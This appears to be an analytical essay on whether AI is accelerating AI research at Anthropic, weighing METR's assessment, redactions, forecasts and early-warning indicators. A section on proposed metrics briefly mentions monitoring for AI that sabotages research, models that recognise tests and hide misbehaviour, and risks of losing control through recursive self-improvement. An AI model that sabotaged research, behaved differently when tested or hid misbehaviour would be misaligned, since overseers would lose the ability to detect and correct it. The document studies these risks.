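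This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval covers only the scatter of the scores around the fitted lines. It doesn't cover the choice of benchmarks, models or statistical method. When METR varied those choices, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny reports. Most of the variants still gave a result near 2, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

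The result was unexpected. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because new ideas become harder to find and past progress relied on growing compute. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026. METR's researchers still disagreed with each other after seeing the data, but most of those on the project came to accept a speedup of about 2x.

### A steeper line or a single jump?

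The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain in ability. After allowing for that gain, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast.

A one-time jump in scores can look like a faster pace. Suppose a company's scores normally rise 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 7. The gain that year is 22 points, about 1.5 times the normal pace. If scores then rise by the usual 15 points the next year, the two-year gain is 37 points instead of 30, or about 1.2 times the normal pace. A longer record of scores would therefore help to distinguish Ord's explanation from METR's.

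There is some support for Ord's reading. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out days after Mythos Preview was announced, showed the new model back on the older, slower trend. But Opus 4.7 came too soon to benefit much from any help Mythos Preview gave researchers. Zvi thinks it is defensible to see a single step at Mythos if you look only at the public models, but not if you include the newer internal ones. Ord's own figure still implies a real acceleration.

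His argument is consistent with METR's finding that training compute was not growing faster than before. Compute can follow the same trend over several years and still increase in steps, because a company may train several models of similar size and then a much larger one.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. This fairly describes how METR reached its view, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence.

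### Why the public index looks steadier

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have scored unusually low, in which case part of their later rise was catching up. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look weaker than they were.

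Epoch AI's public index also gives little sign of a recent doubling in the pace of progress. Its leading score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to the start of September 2026. It went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The leading score is that of the best model released by any company, so a company's progress doesn't change it while that company is behind the leader.

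If catching up explains most of the gap, METR's result is less alarming, because a company that is behind can learn from what others have already shown to be possible. But the public index would also miss a very recent speedup because it includes only released models, and METR's steepest data came from models Anthropic had not yet released. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, argues that the acceleration is visible only when those models are included.

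Naam tried to convert Mythos Preview's AECI score to Epoch AI's scale and found a less impressive jump. His conversion did not match Epoch AI's published score for at least one older model, so this is weak evidence. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, however, partly checked METR's result with public data. Rodriguez writes that Tadepalli had expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it.

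### METR's reasons for doubt

METR listed several ways its estimate could be too high or too low. The list appears in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the opening of the assessment.

| The estimate could be too high because | The estimate could be too low because |
|---|---|
| The index mostly covers tasks that a computer can check | The index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world |
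| Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow | Some growth rates have increased further in recent months |
| Causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks | Automating more research tasks could speed up progress again |

The most important limitation is probably that the main evidence covers almost nothing but verifiable tasks. In METR's own tests in November, models were still poor at designing evaluations and judging arguments. If judgement improves more slowly than programming, an index based mostly on programming overstates progress towards automated research.

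The estimated acceleration of 1.9 would be too high if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during METR's reference period. If its pace then was 20% below normal for a company of its kind, the true acceleration would be about 1.5 (1.9 × 0.8). The whole industry is unlikely to have been slow, since Ho and colleagues' method showed the pace of progress among leading models nearly doubling around April 2024, close to the start of the reference period. The slowness would therefore have to be specific to Anthropic, which fits the idea that it was catching up.

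It is also plausible that benchmark scores understate progress. Rodriguez cites METR's example of mathematics, where scores have not risen much faster even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems. Once a model correctly answers nearly all the questions on a test, the test can't distinguish that level of ability from the ability to do original mathematics.

Revenue doesn't depend on test questions, but it is also inconclusive. Todd calculated earlier in 2026 that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic had become a bigger part of it. Neither company was necessarily growing faster than before. Revenue is also a loose measure of what models can do, because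 it responds to prices and marketing.

### How much of the speedup came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute every year, but it had also done so in the reference period, and continued growth at the same rate can't explain faster progress. This conclusion doesn't cover compute for experiments, which can grow separately from compute for final training runs.

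Causes other than AI were important at first. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains in Mythos Preview and attributed the advances it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that it was fairly confident other factors had caused the speedup of 2025, but that it considered AI a key factor in why the faster trend continued. METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez explains that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would have difficulty sustaining it for a year.

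METR estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress in October 2026. If the pace has doubled, it would have been 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI would then be making progress 2/1.2 ≈ 1.67 times as fast as it would be without it.

That is compatible with Kwa's estimate that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as fast in the second quarter of 2026. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, this uplift would make research 2.5^0.55 = 1.66 times as fast. The close match is partly luck, since both numbers are rough guesses.

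Anthropic's own assumptions imply a weaker effect of uplift on progress than Greenblatt's exponent does. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift from its staff survey and estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold. If progress depends on a fixed power of the uplift, this implies an exponent of about 0.19, and Greenblatt's is almost three times that.

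| Uplift of researchers | Progress with an exponent of 0.55 | Progress with an exponent of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 1.6 |

AI could therefore have made progress about 1.6 times as fast in two ways. Researchers could be about 2.5 times as productive, with progress depending strongly on their work, or about 12 times as productive, as the October staff polls suggest, with progress depending weakly on their work because experiments and compute limit it. Further gains in researchers' productivity would speed up progress much more in the first case, so the difference matters for forecasts.

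The index starts to climb faster around October 2025, by which time Claude could write code by itself for hours, so AI may have contributed. But if AI alone had caused the change, the increase would more likely have been gradual than sudden, because researchers take time to adopt new tools and their work takes time to reach a finished model. Other causes may have produced the initial acceleration, and AI may have become the main reason for the faster pace later.

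According to METR, AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. One researcher described finding promising directions because colleagues could give Claude many ideas and see which worked. AI still couldn't make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but KSL reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that it soon could. The acceleration thus came before AI had replaced researchers. METR had warned in May that this could happen, when it criticised Anthropic for considering only full automation.

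### What readers can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

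The public version gives the index trend and its uncertainty, METR's conclusions and a general description of the withheld material. It leaves out key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. It also doesn't break down the acceleration or AI's share by stage of training. Readers can therefore examine much of the evidence that progress has sped up, but they must rely almost entirely on METR's judgment for the 80% share.

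Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

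This concern is reasonable, because a description of which training methods had improved most would be valuable to a competitor. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had an interest in how the assessment looked. Readers can't tell whether the redactions protect trade secrets, hide weaknesses in METR's reasoning, or do both. The redactions don't seem to have made the result look milder overall, since METR says the hidden evidence strengthened its belief in a doubling.

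Readers also have to trust METR's independence. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on that subject, so the assessment doesn't establish whether safety research is keeping up with the faster pace.

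### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had published several estimates before METR's assessment appeared.

| Date | Document | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview system card | 1.9 or 4.3, depending on the start of the faster period |
| August 2026 | Public risk report | Less than 2 |
| August 2026 | Private risk report | Just below 2, or 1.97 by METR's calculation |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
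| Autumn 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment | 1.9 |

The figures don't all measure the same thing, so they are less consistent than they look. The August report estimated acceleration from leading indicators, which are meant to detect a change before it appears in finished models. The 1.7 and the 1.9 both come from the index. According to Infobae, METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. The difference between the two is well within METR's confidence interval, so it is not good evidence that Anthropic sped up further that autumn.

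The August report caused a more serious disagreement. METR reviewed its public and private versions and found that the public one understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible.

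The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so reporting only that the figure was below 2 made the evidence look more decisive than it was.

The line mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at double the normal pace. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

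Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further the day after the assessment came out, concluding from the public version and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She was giving her own opinion and had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report. Her view doesn't necessarily conflict with her colleagues' view of July, because she was writing about the situation more than three months later.

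Whether she is right depends partly on the baseline. In her summary, the present pace must be double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. METR's estimate of about 2 roughly meets that test. The policy also compares the present pace with what Anthropic would expect now without significant AI contributions. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, a total acceleration of 2 is only 1.67 times that second baseline. Doubling the second baseline would require a total acceleration of about 2.7, which is within METR's range of uncertainty but above its central estimate.

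Anthropic's position changed quickly in its filings for investors. On 26 October it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, partly because of what it expected from future models.

The policy allows forecasts because they can justify precautions before a dangerous model exists. But Zinner points out that the filing did not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, or a date. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would soon share its own analysis of how fast it was progressing and of its position under the policy. Such an analysis could show how much the determination depends on measurements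 and how much on forecasts.

### Could the speedup sustain itself?

Progress that stayed at twice its old pace would be disruptive, but a pace that kept doubling would be far more dangerous. In Rodriguez's scenario, two years of progress at the old rate now take one year, and each further two years' worth could take six months, then three months, then six weeks.

Those three steps would take about ten and a half months. If the sequence continued forever, all the remaining steps would fit into one year, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. No real process can continue like this, because training runs, experiments and building data centres all take time. If each step raised the pace by 10% instead of doubling it, the same three steps would take about 30 months. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how much each improvement speeds up the next one.

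Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year only if the acceleration compounds. Greenblatt called METR's assessment a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years, and Shlegeris put the chance within the next year at about one in three. These are judgements by people who follow the subject closely, but METR's data cover only about a year of faster progress, which is too little to show whether the pace has settled at a higher level or will keep rising.

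METR looked for bottlenecks that might prevent further progress over the next 12 months and found no significant ones in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. But it said it was not confident in this assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. If there is no such bottleneck, progress can continue, but it won't necessarily speed up.

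*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, uses a stricter test, in which better algorithms must keep the acceleration going without any growth in outside inputs such as compute. Anthropic kept adding compute, so METR's result is evidence of a feedback loop, but it does not show that the loop is strong enough to continue without a growing supply of chips and people.

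Past progress would not pass this test without extra feedback from AI doing research. METR's 80% figure suggests that this feedback has begun, but its strength is unclear because we don't know whether researchers got a large uplift and progress responded weakly, or they got a smaller uplift and progress responded strongly. Doubling researchers' uplift again would make progress about 14% faster under the weak response (an exponent of 0.19) and 46% faster under the strong one (0.55).

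Naam found that OpenAI's agents improved more slowly on real research tasks than benchmarks predicted. This is a reason to doubt a very strong feedback loop, since better models can speed up research only to the extent that they help with the work researchers actually do. It gives limited reason for doubt about Anthropic, because OpenAI is a different company and its figures cover tasks that agents complete without help, whereas most of the speedup at Anthropic came from AI working with people.

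## Which indicators give the earliest reliable warning?

METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, thirteen months after the speedup it describes began. At twice the old pace, thirteen months produce more than two years of progress, so anyone who needs time to prepare would want a warning much sooner. They would also need to trust it, because strong precautions are expensive and few companies will take them if the warning might be false.

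### Five tests for an indicator

A good warning indicator would pass five tests. None of the measures in use passes them all.

| Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| It changes before the danger arrives | METR's assessment appeared more than a year after Anthropic's progress sped up |
| It seldom raises false alarms | Ho and colleagues' method for detecting faster progress raised an alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration |
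| It still distinguishes between the strongest models | METR's time horizon becomes very noisy at about 16 hours |
| Outsiders can check it | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| The people it judges can't easily influence it | Anthropic followed up the worrying answers to a staff survey and left the reassuring ones alone |

It is hard to get early warning without also getting more false alarms. Suppose a company updates an indicator every three months. If it acts on the first high reading, it reacts within three months of a change, but it will sometimes react to noise. Waiting for a second high reading can delay its reaction to six months after the change. If models are improving at twice the old pace, they make a year's worth of progress at the old pace in that time. The better choice depends on what the company does in response to a warning. An unnecessary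 outside review wastes some money and time, while halting a training run unnecessarily wastes far more.

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations should lead to a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second trigger is hard to apply, as Anthropic's figures for August 2026 show. Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, but it led or collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic privately estimated that progress was already close to double its normal pace, so anyone counting only the work Claude led would have received the warning too late.

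### The readings from early 2025 to November 2026

The table compares the main indicators. The staff surveys, code counts and index slopes are for Anthropic, and the trials are METR's. Each reading is listed under the period it describes, and a dash marks a period without a comparable figure.

| Indicator | To August 2025 | September 2025 to January 2026 | February to June 2026 | July to November 2026 | What a reader would have concluded |
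|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (50% time horizon) | 50 minutes, then 3 hours | 4 hours 49 minutes | 12 hours, then roughly 16 | More gains on checkable tasks, poor results on two open-ended ones | Rapid improvement throughout, with no clear turning point |
| Randomized trials (uplift) | 0.84 | 1.04 and 1.22, both unreliable | – | 1.8 compared with an older model, on one task | AI slows experts down at first, then probably helps by an unknown amount |
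| Staff surveys (uplift) | 1.5 | 2 | 2, then 4, then about 6 | About 12 | Large and growing gains, if staff can judge them |
| Merged code per person (2021–2024 = 1) | – | 2.5 | 5.8, then 8 | – | Far more code, of uncertain value to research |
| Compute efficiency (gain per year) | 3 | 6, or 16 to 60 for catch-up | 10, with a range of 2 to 50 | – | Too imprecise to reveal a doubling |
| Index slope (multiple of the earlier pace) | – | – | 1.9 or 4.3 | 1.7, then 1.9 | A possible speedup in April, a probable doubling by November |

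A reader at the time had less evidence than the table shows. METR published the follow-up to its trial in February 2026, so in January its only trial result was still that AI slowed experienced developers down. The full series for merged code became available only in mid-2026.

### Which signals came first?

METR dates Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025, but time horizons had started to grow faster before that. METR's March 2025 paper noted that their growth may have sped up in 2024, though according to *METR Time Horizons*, only six data points supported this. That speedup coincided with the first reasoning models, so it probably had a different cause from Anthropic's faster progress.

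A line that keeps rising also gives little idea of when research will speed up. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that many people had wrongly taken METR's paper as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most remote workers within five years. On this reading, METR's paper was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

Staff estimates of uplift rose from 1.5 in August 2025 to a median of 2 in November, around when the pace changed. The forum user wunan quoted a thread whose writer warned that Anthropic's tests of research ability were all close to saturation, and that the company had given very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration. The writer nonetheless suspected that the staff estimates were too high. A reader replied that they didn't believe the estimates at all, because METR's trial had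 found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

That was a good reason to doubt the level of the estimates, but a weaker reason to ignore their growth. The trial was the best measurement available but also the oldest, since it had tested models from early 2025. Because of it, the reader dismissed weaker evidence about newer models.

The first strong public sign from the index came in April 2026, with Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 was back on the old trend days later, so a cautious reader would have waited for more models. Confirmation came in the autumn, partly from models that outsiders could not test.

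The least trustworthy measures thus moved first, and the more solid ones followed. Cotra's argument helps explain this order. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on software improvements, such as better algorithms. For software alone to double the overall pace of progress, it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain. Finding those improvements takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and compute grows no faster than before, researchers' uplift has to be the square of the software speedup, or about 4 to 9.

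Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers would by now need an uplift of about 10, though she thinks much more or much less is plausible. She notes that this is close to the 12 that staff report.

The same reasoning can be run in the other direction. Let u be researchers' uplift and w the share of normal progress that comes from software, with training compute supplying the rest. Leaving out the effect of harder ideas:

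acceleration = (1 − w) + w × √u

Cotra's figures of 2.5 and 3 correspond to a w of two thirds and one half.

| Uplift of researchers | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 9 | 2.0 to 2.3 |

An uplift of 2 would make the index rise only 20% to 30% faster. That would be very hard to detect, since METR's confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 even after a year of faster progress. A company that could measure uplift accurately would notice automation much earlier.

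A laboratory that measured its uplift would still not know how much acceleration to expect. Doubling the pace of progress requires an uplift of about 3.5 by Greenblatt's formula, about 10 by Cotra's reasoning and roughly 40 by Anthropic's estimate of April 2026. A laboratory with a measured uplift of 10 could therefore be well past a doubling or far short of it.

### One laboratory, one episode

The order of events at Anthropic may be a coincidence. If each of the six indicators independently had an even chance of rising before the speedup, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − (1/2)^6, or 98%. Somebody looking back would therefore nearly always find an indicator that seemed to have predicted the speedup.

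The episode is also a poor test because METR thinks causes other than AI contributed heavily to the models' faster improvement in late 2025. Staff may have felt more productive that autumn while something else, such as a research breakthrough, sped up the improvement. The later rise in staff estimates fits METR's view that AI then became the main cause, but that view is based mostly on redacted evidence.

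False alarms are harder still to assess. To estimate how often an indicator gives one, researchers would need laboratories where the indicator rose but the pace of progress stayed the same. OpenAI has published usage figures that could serve as the indicator in such a comparison. In October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 of coding agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Usage at the 90th percentile was $23,000 a day, more than twice the September level. These amounts can also rise because staff switch to a more expensive model. No outside assessor has published a study of OpenAI like METR's of Anthropic, so nobody can say whether progress sped up as usage increased.

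The index showed faster progress around April 2024. Its measurement of the pace was probably accurate, but it would have been a false alarm if taken as a warning of automated research.

### How did the forecasters do?

Most recorded forecasts for 2026 were too low, including those of Ryan Greenblatt and METR's team. Zvi estimates that events are several months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 that many people considered extreme. Cotra thinks METR's findings, taken at face value, imply much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, including the AI 2027 team.

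Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 may have been less wrong than it looks. METR's central estimates imply that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.67, but METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, other factors alone would have given a speedup of 1.06, and AI's factor would be 1.3/1.06 = 1.23, which is inside Greenblatt's range. He called the assessment a big update, which suggests that he doesn't rely on this possibility.

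Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two forecasts that people often merge. One is how soon AI will fully automate AI research, and here the assessment moved him strongly towards earlier dates. The other is whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, and here he changed his mind only moderately. He divides the feedback loop into three steps:

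- **From better models to more research labour.** He now thinks this step is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability led to a large rise in useful labour.
- **From more labour to more research.** A doubling without an obvious shortage of compute rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later.
- **From more research to better models.** Part of the speedup came from progress being easier than before, for instance through reinforcement learning, so this step also looks somewhat stronger.

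Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI caused the speedup should revise their view of the last step more, because if research labour rose less than METR thinks, each unit of research must have produced more improvement.

Large surveys have been too coarse to help with a single year. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two successive surveys, to 2047. The wording of the question can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, so if the wording changed between the surveys, it could explain much of that movement. Forecasters have also had few chances to learn from their mistakes, because few forecasts of this kind have reached their target dates.

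*When AI Builds AI* called increasingly automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise. It reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The participants disagreed about how likely such a surprise was. Some observers at the time regarded AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction, but the fastest forecasts aren't necessarily right. The people who write publicly about METR's assessment are disproportionately those it surprised. The January forecast that time horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027 also hasn't clearly failed, because METR's tasks became too easy to test it.

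### What else companies could measure

Forecasts would need better data to improve. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics, most of which track something other than the speed of research. The table lists each metric, what it would help detect and who could collect it.

| Metric | What it could detect | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research | Whether models could do the work, and whether they gain faster on capabilities than on safety | Companies and outside testers |
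| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add to what AI does alone | Companies and outside researchers, at considerable cost |
| Staged sabotage | How often monitoring catches an AI told to subvert research | Companies, on their own systems |
| Misalignment tests | Whether models tend to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Companies and outside testers |
| Compute efficiency | Faster improvement in algorithms and data | Companies, and outsiders approximately |
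| Staff surveys | Differences in perceived gains between teams, such as safety and pre-training | Companies, with questions designed by third parties |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the important choices | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments |
| Researchers' time by activity | Work handed to AI, and time spent on oversight | Companies, with software built by third parties |
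| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Errors that get past reviewers | Companies |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | AI replacing people, and fewer people left for oversight | Companies, and third parties from public sources |
| Division of compute between uses | A shift towards running AI inside the company | Companies, and third parties from public sources |
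| Capital share of research spending | Spending moving from staff to computing | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Companies |

Lists of what a company's AI agents are permitted to do may give some of the earliest warnings, because a company that follows its own rules has to authorise an action before its agents take it routinely. These lists are also easy to keep. But they don't show how often staff approve an agent's requests without reading them, so they work best alongside records of researchers' time.

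The trials would compare AI alone with people working with AI, which ordinary uplift studies don't do. If AI alone did better, human involvement would no longer improve the result, and a company would be under pressure to remove it. Chan and colleagues warn that the meaning of the comparison depends on how the mixed teams work. It tests the value of oversight if the person reviews the AI's output, but not if the person and the AI do separate tasks.

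The measures of danger also have gaps. Staged sabotage shows whether a company would catch an AI told to cheat, but not whether an AI would cheat unprompted. Tests may understate misalignment because the strongest models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Counting real incidents avoids both problems but misses incidents that nobody notices, so the count could fall because models behave better or because they hide more of their misbehaviour.

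Capital share is easy to calculate, but it can be hard to tell what an increase means. If a company spends $4 billion on compute for research and $1 billion on staff, its capital share is 80%. Doubling the compute spending raises the share to 89%, whether the chips run automated researchers or just larger experiments. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics together. They would be especially concerned if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while the defects in its work increased.

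OpenAI's October update contains early versions of several of these metrics. The company estimates that agents working alone succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An average over such different tasks is of little use for predicting which job AI will take over next. Between January and September, documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77%, through new hires and researchers who moved from other areas. This is rare public evidence on whether safety work is growing, although it measures hours of effort rather than results.

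The company also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, as a separate trade, 40% of its headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person 1/0.6 = 1.7 times as productive. That is far below the factor of 12 from Anthropic's informal polls. The companies differ, and respondents may have assumed they could fall back on weaker AI, but the gap suggests that the form of the question has a large effect on the answer. People may find it easier to compare two resources they know than to imagine their work without AI.

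### METR's questions for the public

Collecting more numbers helps only if somebody knows which questions to answer with them. In October 2026 METR published a set of broad questions about research acceleration that it believes the public must understand to judge the risk of losing control of advanced AI. According to the translation on uncutnews.ch, METR's assessment of Anthropic describes how the internal evidence changed the team's views on these questions, beginning with the pace of capability progress. Zvi says the assessment aimed to find out whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration AI had caused, and whether any important bottleneck would prevent further acceleration.

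An index of capabilities can show whether AI progress has sped up. Attributing the change to AI requires records of staff, compute and researchers' time, and identifying bottlenecks requires data on how much a company gains from extra compute, data or labour. An outsider with only benchmark scores can therefore learn that progress has sped up, but not whether it is likely to speed up again.

### When an indicator becomes a goal

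The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. A measure of AI progress can break down in a similar way when developers compete on it. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom* describes OpenAI and Anthropic fighting to outdo each other's time horizons, and investors studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is slowing. METR made the chart to warn of risks, but it also works as an advertisement, which gives developers a reason to train models on tasks that resemble those in the test.

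OpenAI has made research automation a target. The Indian Express reports that the company says it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. OpenAI defined the previous goal, an automated research intern, took the measurements and declared the goal met, so its announcement is weak evidence for outsiders even if every figure is correct.

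If OpenAI succeeds, its model really will automate research. The indicator will have been accurate, but the company will have been working to bring about the event that the indicator was supposed to warn of. This is more dangerous than the usual problem with targets, which is that people improve the number without improving what it represents. OpenAI says its reports don't express an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people. An automated researcher could stay under human direction, but the company would then be so close to full automation that people would stay involved more because of its choices than because of any technical limit.

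Developers can also have reasons to keep an indicator low, because crossing a safety threshold brings obligations, whereas a high score attracts customers and investors. The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show how much freedom a threshold leaves a developer to choose the more comfortable description. An indicator is most trustworthy when its result goes against the developer's interest.

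### The case for capability tests

Tests of what models can do are cheap to repeat, and outsiders can run them on any public model. The tests can also give warning before a company uses a model widely in its research, because a model must have an ability before anyone can use it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. They recommend secret test sets, new tasks generated by a program for each test, and benchmarks with new questions every month, run by organisations outside the laboratories.

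Some tests still separate the strongest models, including Anthropic's test of how well a model could substitute for its researchers. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. Model 2's score is clearly higher, but nobody knows what score would mean that a model could replace the staff. Chan and colleagues say more generally that benchmark scores might show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

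A test can also miss an acceleration that has already begun. METR's NanoGPT experiment, published in July 2026, found only small gains. According to The Decoder, the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. By then, Anthropic's progress had been unusually fast for about nine months. The agents in the experiment worked alone, while Anthropic gained mostly from AI that assisted people. The experiment also didn't include Anthropic's strongest models.

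### The case for measuring uplift

Uplift includes the assistance that such tests miss, and by Cotra's reasoning it should rise well before the index. The main difficulty is measuring it accurately. One way would be to repeat METR's fixed-task experiment with each new model, compare it with the previous model, and multiply the speedups. If one model makes people 1.8 times as fast as its predecessor did and the next adds another factor of 1.5, the combined speedup is a factor of 2.7.

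Errors in such a chain multiply along with the gains. If each link could be off by 20%, three links could together be off by a factor of about 1.7 (1.2³). The task must also stay difficult enough for several generations of models and resemble research more than a speed contest does. Even so, a repeated experiment with modest errors would be better evidence than staff polls.

I would expect the cost to be acceptable for a large laboratory.

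### The case for internal access

Only someone with a company's internal records can connect uplift to the pace of progress and separate AI's contribution from that of staff and compute. Sarma and colleagues consider outside inference far less reliable than monitoring by the laboratories themselves, and the evidence from 2026 supports them. METR's May review of Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on private material, including results of the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In August, a reader of Anthropic's private risk report would have seen an estimate close to 2 almost three months before the public did.

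Access was still slow, as METR needed eleven weeks. Anthropic itself had already published a slope of 1.9 in April, so the assessment mostly confirmed an earlier warning. It also depended on Anthropic's permission, and readers could not check the most important evidence. Evaluators embedded in a company could shorten the delay. Anthropic has promised to admit them, and in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, its co-founder Sam McCandlish cites METR's work as an example of why they are a good idea.

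Voluntary access leaves out the companies that refuse. OpenAI wants the law to require AI laboratories to track indicators of self-improvement and report them publicly. IFP, a science and technology policy think tank, proposes that Congress legislate on incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research. Zvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. A legal duty would help most with comparing laboratories, because the same figures from several companies would show how often faster progress follows a rise in uplift or AI use.
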